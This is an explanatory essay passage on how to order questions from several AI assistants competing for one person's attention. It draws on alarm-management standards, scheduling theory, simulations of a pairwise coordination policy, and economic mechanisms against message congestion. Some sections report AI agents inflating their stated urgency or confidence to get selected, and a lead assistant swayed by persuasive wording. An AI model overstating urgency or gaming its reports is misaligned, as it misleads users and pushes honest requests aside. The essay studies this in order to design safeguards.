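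### Reviewing alarms in a control room

Operators of refineries and chemical plants had a related problem, and their industry responded by questioning whether each alarm should exist. Its main references are ISA-18.2, an American standard; IEC 62682, its international counterpart; and *Alarm Systems* (Publication 191) from EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment. The current edition of *Alarm Systems* is the fourth (2024).

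The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as an indication of a problem that requires the operator to act. In an alarm review, called *rationalization*, engineers and operators ask of each alarm what the operator should do, what will happen if the operator doesn't act, and how much time there is. If the operator has nothing to do, the message should not be an alarm, though the plant may still log it or show it on a screen. The reviewers give each remaining alarm a priority based on the consequences and the time available.

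The plant then measures the result. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives an example of typical targets, along with limits at which the plant should investigate:

| Measure | Target | Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Low-priority share | About 80% | Under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | About 15% | Over 25% |
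| High-priority share | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1–5% | Over 20% |

Plants often copy the targets from the standards but set the investigation limits themselves, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. A UCSF nurse with two patients would have heard about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes, which is over the target, and a nurse with three patients would have been over the limit.

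The standards recommend a share of alarms for each priority level because a high-priority signal is informative only if it is rare. Plants find it hard to keep to these shares. In a student dissertation that compared plant data with the standards, Hills found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. The engineer who configures a single alarm may have a good reason for making it high priority, and the excess becomes visible only when someone adds up all the alarms. Ten restrained assistants present the same difficulty, and in both cases somebody has to count the signals across all the sources.

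The targets don't transfer directly, because responding to alarms is a large part of an operator's job, while the writer has a document to finish and would find one alert every ten minutes intolerable. A rate limit also does nothing about accuracy. The ten assistants with their ten false alerts a day would meet every rate target in the table while being wrong 99% of the time. The question "What should the user do, and by when?" is more useful, because it has a clear answer for the fraud alert and the coupon question but none for a message that a task is going well.

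### The Milford Haven refinery

Average alarm rates can also hide *alarm floods*, the critical periods when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, the excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the control screens gave them no overview of the process.

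Better detectors would not have prevented this flood, because a plant in serious trouble has many real problems at once. Suppressing alarms during certain phases, as aircraft do, helps only if the designers foresaw the phase. The operators needed a picture of the whole process so they could notice that liquid was going into a vessel and not coming out. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* similarly says that a review that reduces the number of alarms is not enough if the remaining ones don't help operators understand what is happening.

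For the writer, the equivalent might be an internet outage that makes ten assistants fail within a minute. Each would send a true and urgent alert, so a filter that removed only false alerts would deliver all ten.

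## Which assistant's question the person should answer first

After an arbiter filters out the false alerts and merges the duplicates, several genuine questions may remain. Scheduling theory has had a good way to order them since the 1950s, at least in the simplest case. Ordering them is harder when the assistants could find some of the answers themselves.

### Ordering questions by the cost of delay

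A task's *delay weight* is how much is lost by leaving it unfinished for one more period. If all the questions take equally long to answer and only the person can answer them, the person should answer them in descending order of delay weight. This is the simplest case of a rule that Wayne Smith published in 1956. When some questions take longer to answer than others, the rule is to divide each delay weight by the time the answer takes and put the highest result first.

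Suppose the writer needs four minutes to decide about the fare, which loses 2 units a minute, and half a minute to answer the coupon question, which loses 0.5 units a minute. Deciding about the fare first delays the coupon question by four minutes and loses 2 units. Answering the coupon question first delays the fare decision by half a minute and loses 1 unit, so the coupon question should go first even though its task is less urgent. The same comparison works for any two neighboring questions in a queue, and swapping a pair that is in the wrong order always lowers the total loss.

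An arbiter would have to estimate how long the person will take to answer each question. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) proves that if the true time can be anything from the estimate up to α times the estimate, the order based on the estimates causes at most √α times the lowest possible total harm from delay. So if answers take up to four times as long as predicted, that order causes at most twice as much harm as the best one. No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio, even if it uses α. This is the worst case, and ordinary errors would presumably do less harm.

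Smith's rule also assumes that a task loses value at a steady rate, whereas the cheap fare loses most of its value when the airline's hold runs out. For firm deadlines, *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) presents J. R. Jackson's 1955 rule, which is to take the earliest deadline first. If any order meets every deadline, this one does, and otherwise it minimizes the longest delay past a deadline. The arbiter can apply the rule without knowing how long the answers take, but the rule ignores how much is lost when a deadline is missed.

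Jackson's rule still works when new questions arrive during the day, if the person can set aside a half-finished answer to work on a question with an earlier deadline. If the person has to finish each answer before starting another, no known method is guaranteed to find the best order quickly. Setting an answer aside also disrupts the person, as other interruptions do.

### Scores for robots that need help

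People who supervise several robots have a similar problem, except that a robot may manage without their help. The paper *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) lists several ways to decide which robot to help, including weighing the pros and cons before a robot requests help, having a program filter the requests, and ranking robots by how soon they are likely to stop.

In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider delivery robots that move through a city and sometimes get stuck until an operator helps them. They give each robot a score called a Whittle index. If operators charged a fee for each period of help, a robot's score would be the highest fee at which accepting help was still at least as good as declining it. Each available operator helps one of the robots with the highest positive scores.

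In 100 simulated cases with up to four robots and two operators, this method always came within about 13% of the optimum. In larger simulations, it did better than three simpler kinds of rule. The worst of these was to help any robot that was stuck. The method took about two millionths of a second to choose among nine robots, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took up to a minute.

The method requires knowing each robot's chances of succeeding and of getting stuck, with and without help. The score also exists only if a robot that should decline help at one fee should also decline it at every higher fee. This condition held in 940 to 999 of 1,000 random cases, depending on how heavily Dahiya and colleagues discounted future outcomes.

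A score like this would suit the writer's assistants because each score depends on only one task, so an arbiter could add a fifth assistant without recalculating the other four scores. But when assistants can also look for answers themselves, such scores sometimes give the wrong order.

### A model in which assistants search, work or ask

Wang and colleagues model this situation with a manager who has delegated several purchases, each to a different assistant. An assistant doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. This limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. The assistant can do work that doesn't depend on the limit, such as comparing prices.

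Time is divided into periods. In each one, an assistant can search the records once, do one unit of other work, or wait. It can also have a question pending while it searches or works. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the assistant withdraws its question. A task is finished when the assistant has the missing information and has done all the other work.

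A central controller first decides which questions to submit, before it observes whether the person is available. If the person is available, the controller chooses one pending question for them to answer, not necessarily the oldest. Each assistant then searches, works or waits.

The controller has to weigh four costs:

| Cost | Symbol | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Delay weight | w | Each period in which the task is unfinished |
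| Search | c | Each search of the records |
| Asking | κ | Each question submitted, for the interruption |
| Answering | η | Each answer, for the person's time |

It tries to minimize the expected value of

Σ (wᵢCᵢ + cᵢSᵢ + κᵢQᵢ) + ηH

where the sum runs over the tasks, Cᵢ is the number of periods until task i is finished, Sᵢ is its number of searches, Qᵢ is its number of questions (0 or 1), and H is the number of answers the person gives. A question that the assistant withdraws costs κ but not η.

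Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. If p is the probability that they do, and α is now the probability that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third.

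Consider an assistant with no other work whose question is already pending. While the person is away, it should keep searching as long as

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which is the burden of the answer plus the average wait of 1/a periods. If w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a success saves 3 units, and the assistant should stop searching after five failures.

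The assistant should search longer before asking when an interruption is more disruptive. In the same example, it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, and after three failures if κ is 8. When an interruption is only slightly disruptive, the assistant does best to ask immediately and keep searching until the person gets to the question.

### When asking more often costs less

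Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can make it better for an assistant to ask the person sooner, even though that work could keep it busy without interrupting anyone. In one example, w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, the person is available half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of settling the matter. With no other work, the average cost is 3.10 if the assistant searches first and 3.30 if it asks first. With one unit of other work, these become 3.60 and 3.55, so asking first becomes better.

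The 3.55 is the average of three possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In every case, the question and the first period's delay add 1 each. Half the time, the person answers during that period while the assistant does its other work, which adds 1, for a total of 3. Otherwise the assistant searches, which adds 0.1. If the search succeeds, one more period of work brings the total to 3.1. If it fails, the wait and the answer add 3 on average, for a total of 5.1. The last two outcomes each have a probability of 25%.

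An assistant with other work to do should ask its question right away, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. Searching for the answer itself would take time from that work. In the writer's case, a coding assistant that still has half the checkout to build should ask about the coupon rule now and continue building. If the coupon rule is the only thing left, it should check the project's files first.

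Asking first is worthwhile here only because the assistant can search afterwards and withdraw the question. If asking meant giving up the search, asking first would cost 4, so it would be better to search first, which costs 3.60. The option to withdraw lowers the cost from 3.60 to 3.55. It also raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though it lets assistants take questions back.

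The saving is about 1%, and it disappears if the burden of answering is 1.2 units instead of 1. A designer who underestimated that burden would give the person more questions for no benefit.

The pattern extends beyond this example. When assistants could search repeatedly, Wang and colleagues found that one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the single-task cases they calculated. Withdrawal lowered the cost in all of them and also raised the number of answers in 19% to 40%. Counting questions is therefore a bad way to judge how well assistants use someone's attention.

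### How a third task reverses the order

Wang and colleagues use three tasks to show why the right order depends on all the waiting questions. Task A might be a flight booking that needs a frequent-flyer number, which is probably in an old email. Task B might be the checkout, which needs a coupon rule that is unlikely to be in the project's notes. Task C might be a dinner invitation, which only the user can decide whether to accept.

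| Task | Delay weight | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, the assistants have no other work, and one search is enough to find whatever is in the records. A search costs 0.01, and asking and answering cost 0.05 each. The expected total cost depends on the question the person answers first:

| Answered first | With A and B | With A, B and C |
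|---|---|---|
| A | **6.100** | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | **7.360** |
| C | – | 7.860 |
| None | 7.260 | 8.935 |

With only A and B, the first period's delay costs 5, and the question, the answer and one search cost 0.11. If the person answers A while B's assistant searches, the search fails 90% of the time. A failure adds 1.1 for B, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. If the person answers B while A's assistant searches, the search fails 25% of the time. A failure adds 4.1 for A, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135. The person should answer A first because that total is lower, and Smith's rule suggests the same order.

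Task C adds 0.5 to the first period's delay and will certainly need an answer afterwards. If the person answers A, there is a 90% chance that B and C are both still waiting, which adds 2.2, and a 10% chance that only C is, which adds 0.6. The total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.65. If the person answers B, there is a 25% chance that A and C are both still waiting, which adds 5.2, and a 75% chance that only C is, which adds 0.6. The total is 5.61 + 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 7.36.

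Answering A takes up the person's time with a question the assistant would probably have answered by searching. This doesn't matter much when there are two tasks, because few others are waiting. With three, if the assistant finds the answer to A, the person can deal with C one period earlier.

This means no score calculated task by task can always be right. A's details are the same in both situations, and so are B's, so a score that depends only on a task's own details and the person's availability gives each task the same number both times. But A should rank above B when there are two tasks and below B when there are three. A Whittle index would fail here for the same reason.

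The mistake seems to be rare and fairly minor. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three such tasks and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks was strictly better to answer first, both with and without the third. Adding the third task reversed their order in 2.0% of these and changed the best decision in 0.8%. In the worked example, answering A when B is best gives a result about 4% worse. These results favor a simple arbiter, at least for small sets of tasks like these.

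### The price of shared attention

To take account of how tasks delay each other, Wang and colleagues calculate a price for each pair of tasks. The *price of shared attention* is the extra expected cost that two tasks bear because they must share one person. If Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the lowest expected costs of tasks i and j when each has its own person, and Vᵢⱼ is the lowest cost when they share one, the price is

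Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

The price has a simple form when only the person can answer both questions and neither assistant has other work. The person should answer the question with the higher delay weight first, so the other one waits for the person's next available period, which comes 1/a periods later on average. The price is therefore

Δᵢⱼ = min(wᵢ, wⱼ) / a

Suppose two tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1, and the person is available half the time. Sharing the person then adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the total weighted delay. Adding up the delays confirms this. If each task had its own person, both would wait two periods on average, for a weighted total of 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. If they share one person, who answers the more urgent task first, the less urgent task waits four periods on average, and the total is 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12. The burden of asking and answering is the same either way.

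In this simple case, adding up the extra weighted time for each pair also gives the right total for more than two tasks. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the total weighted time would be 14 if each task had its own person. The three pairs add 4, 2 and 2, bringing the total to 22. Answering the questions in that order also gives 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 22.

When assistants can search or have other work, adding up the losses from delay usually gives only an approximation. Other work tends to reduce the loss, because the person may have time to answer both questions before either assistant needs its answer. For example, a coding assistant that will be busy for another hour can wait that long for an answer without delaying anyone.

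The penalty for sharing the person explains the reversal in the three-task example. If an arbiter ignored it and added up the loss from each remaining task as if that task had its own person, the total would be 7.200 for answering A first and 7.235 for answering B first, so it would choose A. But two tasks that are still waiting have to share the person, which adds a penalty of 0.5 for either B and C or A and C. This penalty applies 90% of the time after answering A, which adds 0.45, and 25% of the time after answering B, which adds 0.125. The totals are then 7.650 and 7.360, so B comes first.

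### The pairwise policy

Wang and colleagues turn this calculation into a method for any number of tasks, called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. In every period, the controller then considers the possible plans. Each plan specifies which new question to submit, if any, which question the person should answer if they are available, and what each assistant should do whether or not they are.

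For each plan, the controller adds the current period's costs to the expected future cost, which it estimates from the single-task costs and the prices of the pairs. It chooses the cheapest plan, observes what happens, and repeats the calculation in the next period. The number of calculations needed to solve the whole problem exactly grows exponentially with the number of tasks, whereas the number of pairs grows much more slowly, reaching 1,128 with 48 tasks.

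Comparing questions two at a time can miss a shortage of the person's time that arises only with a larger group. Suppose 12 equally urgent tasks each have nine periods of other work, the person is always available, and asking and answering cost nothing. The person could answer any two questions in time, so every price is zero and the controller has no reason to prefer an answer now to one later. A version that postponed questions in such ties waited until the person could no longer keep up, and its cost was 163, compared with an optimum of 114. The actual policy breaks ties by having a question answered, which is optimal in this example.

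The policy's performance is guaranteed only in some situations. It is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no remaining search can succeed, so that the person has to answer every open question, its result is at most twice as bad as the optimum. In 180 simulated cases of this kind, it was optimal in 175 and at most 6% worse than the optimum in the other five. For cases where searches can still succeed, Wang and colleagues offer a way to check how far the policy could be from the optimum, but the check takes about as much computation as finding the optimum.

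### Results in simulations

The main test used 864 sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the optimum. They differed in the amount of other work, the person's availability, the chance that a search would succeed, and the cost of searching. Wang and colleagues compared the pairwise policy with the same method without prices and with three simple rules:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
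|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, highest delay weight first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The two rules under which assistants always ask differ only in the order of the questions. Sorting the questions by delay weight cut the average excess cost almost in half, so even this simple step is worth taking.

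Most of the remaining improvement came from deciding well when to search and when to ask. The method without prices already does this for each task separately. Adding prices saved only another 1.1% on average, although it saved up to 17.4% in individual cases. Someone with four assistants would therefore usually gain little from the full calculation.

The prices helped most when the search cost was high. An assistant that considers only its own task prefers to ask the person in that case, because the search cost exceeds what a search is likely to save. The prices also reflect the benefit to the other assistants, since a successful search leaves the person free to answer one of their questions. With a search cost of 1.5, four tasks and no other work, the prices saved 3.9% on average. With a search cost of 0.1, they saved almost nothing, because the assistants searched even without the prices.

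As the number of tasks in the simulations rose from four to 48, the average saving over the method without prices grew from 2.3% to 12.1%. With 48 tasks, the person also answered about five fewer questions. Wang and colleagues could not calculate the optimum for sets this large, so it is unclear how much better a policy could do. Each decision took 0.044 seconds on a personal computer, which is fast enough for an arbiter to use the method.

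### A trial with language models

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out the tasks. Each assistant had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit, but it was not told the limit. A search returned six documents, and if it succeeded, these included the real limit along with drafts, outdated versions and suppliers' recommendations. The assistants chose the right supplier all 640 times, recognized the limit in all 91 successful searches, and rejected all 276 sets of documents that did not contain it.

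The policies decided when each assistant searched, worked or asked, so the trial didn't test whether a language model would make these decisions well. It did show that coordination can matter when the person is often unavailable. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the pairwise policy, the method without prices and the rule of always asking had identical costs. When searches were equally expensive but the person was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy's average cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 for the other two.

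In that setting, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with the method without prices, but the standard deviation was 27.2%, and there were only ten sets of tasks. Most of the variation came from when the person was available. The mathematical model predicts a saving of 9.4% there, which is better evidence than the ten trials if the model's assumptions hold.

### Where the assumptions could fail

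One assumption is that every answer and every successful search is correct. But the travel assistant might find a five-year-old seat preference and withdraw a question it should have asked. The assistants in the model also never proceed on a guess and fix the work later, although this often takes the least effort for something like a button's color. And they always know when they lack information. Jin and colleagues regard recognizing this as an unsolved problem, because an assistant has to distinguish missing information that would change what it does from choices the user has left to it.

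The controller also needs the probabilities, and Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong values on 144 sets of four tasks. With correct values, the pairwise policy was on average 0.10% worse than the optimum. Wrong values for the chance of finding an answer or for the person's availability raised this average to at most 0.74%, but the worst single case, in which the person's availability was underestimated by 0.2, was 10.3% worse than the optimum. With this error, the method without prices did better on average, presumably because the prices made the person seem busier than they were and led the assistants to search too much.

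This test did not include wrong delay weights, which may be harder to estimate than the probabilities. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) learned such priorities by observing which robot a user chose to control when there were only a few, then used those choices to predict which one the user would choose from a larger fleet. An arbiter could similarly observe which question the writer answers first when only two or three are waiting. But the writer may pick the easiest question or the one at the top of the screen, and the arbiter would then learn the wrong priorities.

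The person in the model is also unusually cooperative. In the trial with language models, the person was played by a script that answered every question the controller chose and did not simulate fatigue. Every answer took one period, and the penalty for interrupting was the same whether the person was busy or free. Real people often check in, answer several questions in a row and then leave. Wang and colleagues point out that questions should be ready when such a session starts. The model also begins with a fixed set of tasks, so the controller never has to keep the person free for an urgent task that might arrive later.

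The single controller may be the hardest assumption to meet. It needs every task's delay weight, remaining work and failed searches, and it controls whether each assistant searches. This is feasible when one company runs all the assistants, as with several coding agents in Codex. But the writer's bank and travel company would have to give this information to a shared program and follow its instructions. They would also have to report their delay weights honestly, even though a higher weight would usually get their question answered sooner.

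## Who arbitrates, and what keeps assistants from overstating urgency

The writer's four assistants have no central controller like the one in the model by Wang and colleagues. The user, a lead assistant, the operating system or a shared protocol could each do part of that controller's job.

### Four possible arbiters

| Arbiter | What it must know | Private data it sees | What happens when it fails | Whose interests its owner has |
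|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What each request asks and how long it can wait | Everything, but the data are the user's own | Requests go unread, or reading them becomes the interruption | The user's |
| Lead assistant | The content and deadline of each request, and what the user is doing | Every request, and probably the calendar and open documents | An urgent request can disappear without anyone noticing | Its maker's, which may also sell a competing assistant |
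| Operating system | The sender, the priority level and the user's settings | Which apps the user has open, and often the text of notifications | Every user of the device may get the same mistake | The device maker's, which may also sell an assistant |
| Protocol | What assistants declare about their requests | Little beyond the declarations | An assistant that breaks the rules gets ahead of those that follow them | Those of the companies that write it |

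By default, the user decides which assistant's request comes first. Users know their own priorities better than any program does, and this arrangement doesn't require showing the requests to another company. But users have to read the requests to rank them, which takes up the attention that ranking was supposed to save. That is tolerable for a couple of requests but becomes unworkable by the time there are forty.

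An Anthropic engineer set up a lead assistant, an agent that triages other agents' requests. Because it reads the messages, it can notice when the travel and calendar assistants disagree about the same meeting, but it also sees the bank's alert, the travel plans and the source code. Persuasive wording might move a request up the list, since the lead assistant is a language model reading text that other companies wrote. If it wrongly holds back the fraud alert, the bank may assume that the user has seen it. The user should at least be able to open a list of everything the lead assistant has held back.

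An operating system controls the screen and the speaker, so an assistant can't easily get around it on that device. It can also detect that the user is typing or on a call without telling the assistants. But it usually can't tell when the coding assistant has run out of other work, and it may not see requests on the user's other devices.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, shows what current protocols cover. The application the user runs is the *client*, and each outside service is a *server*. A server may ask the user a question only while it is processing a request from the client. The client must show which server is asking and let the user decline or cancel. If a server needs a password or payment details, it must send the user to a web page instead of using a form, so that this information does not pass through the client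 or the language model.

These rules protect the user's data and identify the sender, but they leave the interface to the client and include no method for ranking questions from several servers. A client that shows questions in the order they arrive complies with the rules. The bank could send the fraud alert through this procedure only if the client had a request open with the bank when the thief used the card.

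Other protocols have similar gaps. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol would let a client present questions from all its agents in one consistent form, which would help the user find them but wouldn't put them in order. In a protocol from Microsoft, the server resumes a blocked operation after the user accepts, declines or cancels the request for input. A question the user overlooks can therefore hold up a task indefinitely.

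In the most practical arrangement, the operating system would probably enforce limits on interruptions, a lead assistant the user trusts would order the requests, and the user could overrule both. All three would still depend partly on the assistants' own reports of how urgent their requests are.

### Why declared urgency inflates

Suppose three tasks, each run by a different assistant, lose 8, 5 and 2 units for every period they wait, and the user answers one question per period. If the user answers them in that order, the total loss is 8 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 24 units. If the third assistant claims that its task loses 9 units per period, it goes first, and its actual loss falls from 6 units to 2. The other two tasks each wait one period longer, which adds 13 units to their combined loss. The exaggeration lets the third assistant finish sooner but leaves the user 9 units worse off.

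Assistants can come to overstate urgency even if nobody intends to deceive the user. A company that judges its assistant by how quickly it finishes tasks will tend to keep whatever wording gets quick answers from the user. Once some assistants exaggerate, an honest one has to wait behind them, so its maker has a reason to make it exaggerate too.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for shopping in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*. In their model, a user's agent compares recommendations from competing platforms, and each platform can overstate its product's relevance. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the highest possible relevance. No platform can do better by changing its claims while the others keep theirs, and the agent in effect chooses at random. With requests worth 8, 5 and 2,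 a random choice is worth 5 on average, while the best choice is worth 8.

There is some evidence that language models respond to this incentive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of six agents competing for two places. They fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when agents were given a neutral request to report again. Of the agents eligible for this comparison, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

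The experiment suggests that a designer can't rely on a model's reports staying accurate once those reports determine which assistant gets attention. It doesn't show that assistants exaggerate this much in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agents what the payoffs were.

### Information congestion

Even assistants that never exaggerate can send too many requests. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, analyze this problem for junk mail, spam and telemarketing. They treat the receiver's attention as a common resource, like an open fishery. Each sender considers how likely its own message is to be read and ignores the messages it crowds out.

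In their model, n messages arrive and the receiver examines φ of them at random. Sending a message costs γ, and senders differ in the profit π they make if the receiver examines it. Senders join in, most profitable first, until the last one just breaks even:

(φ/n) · π(n) = γ

For example, suppose 100 senders would each profit from having a message read, by amounts that fall steadily from 10 units to zero, and the user reads 20 messages. If sending costs 0.5 units, 80 of them send a message, and each message has a 25% chance of being read. If a fee raises the cost to 2 units, only 50 send one, and the chance rises to 40%. The average profit from the 20 messages read rises from 6 units to 7.5. The total gain rises from 80 units to 125, after subtracting the original 0.5 units for each message sent and counting the fees as income for somebody.

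A small fee on messages may benefit the user as well. Anderson and de Palma assume that people read more when they expect the average message to be more useful. If the messages that are most profitable for senders are also the most useful to the receiver, a small fee raises the average usefulness, so the receiver reads more. But if the receiver would already read more messages than are sent, a fee does harm by discouraging messages that would have benefited both sides. An arbiter should therefore not charge for questions when assistants are asking too few.

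A fee also fails when the most profitable messages aren't the most useful. Anderson and de Palma call this "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the principle that bad money drives out good. If the travel assistant's maker earns a commission on every booking and the coding assistant's maker earns nothing from a coupon question, a higher fee silences the coding assistant first. In the extreme case, the receiver expects so little from the average message that they stop reading any of them.

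The writer can see who sent each message, which is one advantage over the receiver in the model. Anderson and de Palma also consider a receiver who glances at the envelopes and throws some away unopened. Congestion can still arise among the messages that look worth opening, and an assistant's request would usually be one of these.

### Budgets

An *attention budget* discourages exaggeration without charging money, by limiting how often each assistant may interrupt the user. If the travel assistant may interrupt three times a week and uses one interruption to report a small saving, it has fewer left for a canceled flight. Exaggerating urgency can therefore hurt the assistant's own tasks.

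The cap should depend on how much attention is available. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow rules for when to involve a person. The company can adjust the thresholds when it is short of staff. An arbiter could similarly lower the cap when the user has a day full of meetings.

Equal budgets would suit the writer's assistants poorly, since a coding assistant may need ten answers a day and a banking assistant one a year. A company could also split one assistant into three to get three budgets, so the arbiter would have to cap each company rather than each assistant. And if an assistant uses up its budget on Thursday, the cap can block an alert about a real emergency on Friday.

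### Reputation

An arbiter can instead learn how much to discount each assistant's claims. Zheng and colleagues do this by keeping a correction ω for each platform and subtracting it from the platform's reports. Whenever the user chooses a platform's item and finds out its true value r, the user's agent compares this with the reported value A and updates the correction:

new ω = ω + η · (A − r − ω)

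Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the travel assistant always declares an urgency of 9 for requests that turn out to deserve a 3. With η = 0.5, the correction is 3 after the first request, 4.5 after the second and 5.25 after the third. The arbiter therefore treats the next 9 as a 3.75.

This works well against steady exaggeration, which the arbiter can subtract, but less well against an assistant that reports honestly for months and exaggerates only when a large commission is at stake. Zheng and colleagues' guarantee for the user therefore gets weaker the more a platform's exaggeration varies.

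Learning also takes longer with more senders, because each choice reveals the truth about only one of them. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user's original platform offers items worth 0.5. Then 19 others join, one offering items worth 1 and the rest offering worthless ones, and all 20 claim a value of 1. Over the first ten choices, the user gets at most 0.15 on average, less than a third of the 0.5 from staying with the original platform. In tests based on Amazon data, the corrections reduced the effect of overstatement, but average utility remained below that of the original platform.

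An arbiter for assistants also needs somebody to judge how urgent a request really was. Asking the user about every request would take more of their attention than asking about a small random sample. The sample should include some requests that the arbiter held back. Otherwise, the arbiter would never find out that it had been discounting an honest assistant's claims of urgency too heavily.

### Refundable deposits

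*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an *attention bond*, a deposit that a stranger must risk to get a message delivered. The recipient sets the amount in advance and, after reading the message, can keep the deposit or return it. A sender with a useful message can therefore expect to pay little, while a spammer repeatedly loses the deposit.

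A deposit uses information that a filter lacks, because senders know what their messages contain before anyone opens them. It can even do better than a perfect filter, which blocks every slightly unwelcome message, including some worth a great deal to the sender. A deposit can compensate the recipient for reading those messages. A flat tax, by comparison, charges friends and strangers alike.

However, the recipient may set the deposit too high. Suppose a message is worth anything from 0 to 10 units to its sender, with every value equally likely. Sending it is free apart from the deposit, and reading it leaves the recipient 2 units worse off on average. If the recipient always keeps the deposit, then by Loder and colleagues' formulas the best deposit is 6 units for the recipient but 2 units for both sides together. The higher deposit stops half the messages the lower one would allow.

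Loder and colleagues give several reasons why recipients might return deposits anyway. Returning them shows interest in further contact and attracts useful senders with little to spend. Recipients may also compete for the same senders. And two people who correspond often would find it a nuisance to keep demanding deposits from each other.

Loder and colleagues designed the bond for a first message between strangers, after which the recipient can add a good sender to a list of approved contacts. The writer has already approved all four assistants, so the bond would do nothing in its original form. It might work better as a condition for marking messages as high priority. A company that marks a message as urgent would lose its deposit if the user decides that the message could have waited. The money could go to charity, a variant Loder and colleagues mention, so that the user isn't tempted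 to decide this every time.

They also cite an experiment in which people who were charged to send email became more selective and sent fewer messages. Recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. A deposit may therefore reduce the number of urgent labels without making users trust the ones that remain.

### An auction for the next answer

An arbiter can also set the price by auction. Suppose the user has time to answer only one assistant, and three assistants report that an answer is worth 8, 5 and 2 to them. The first wins and pays 5, the highest value the others reported. This is the value the others lose when it wins, because the second assistant would otherwise have received the answer.

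Each assistant does best by reporting its true value, because the winner's own report doesn't affect the price. If the first assistant's true value is 8, it wins with any report above 5, pays 5 and gains 3. Reporting 100 would gain it nothing more, and if it reported 4 it wouldn't get the answer. The second and third assistants could win only by reporting more than 8, and would then pay 8 for an answer worth 5 to the second and 2 to the third. The same reasoning applies whatever the others report.

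The losing assistants usually still need their answers later. If the three values are delay weights and the user answers one question per period, the first assistant should pay 5 + 2 = 7, because it delays both of the others by a period. The second should pay 2 and the third nothing. An assistant with a weight of 2 that reached the front by exaggerating would pay 13 to avoid two periods of delay, which are worth only 4 to it. Like the price of shared attention, the charge reflects the delay that one task causes another.

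The most urgent request may not always be the best one to answer. According to Wang and colleagues, Costen and colleagues (2024) designed a bidding mechanism for shared human assistance that also factors in what the arbiter would learn about the operator's performance. An arbiter with a new user might similarly give some weight to learning which kinds of question that person answers well.

Zhou and colleagues tested a related charge with language models. They began with a scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence. By itself, the rule reduced the inflation from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty for exaggerating by d is proportional to d², so a small exaggeration is barely penalized, while being selected brings a fixed benefit. If selection is worth 0.01 and the penalty is exactly d², an agent gains from any exaggeration smaller than 0.1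 that gets it selected.

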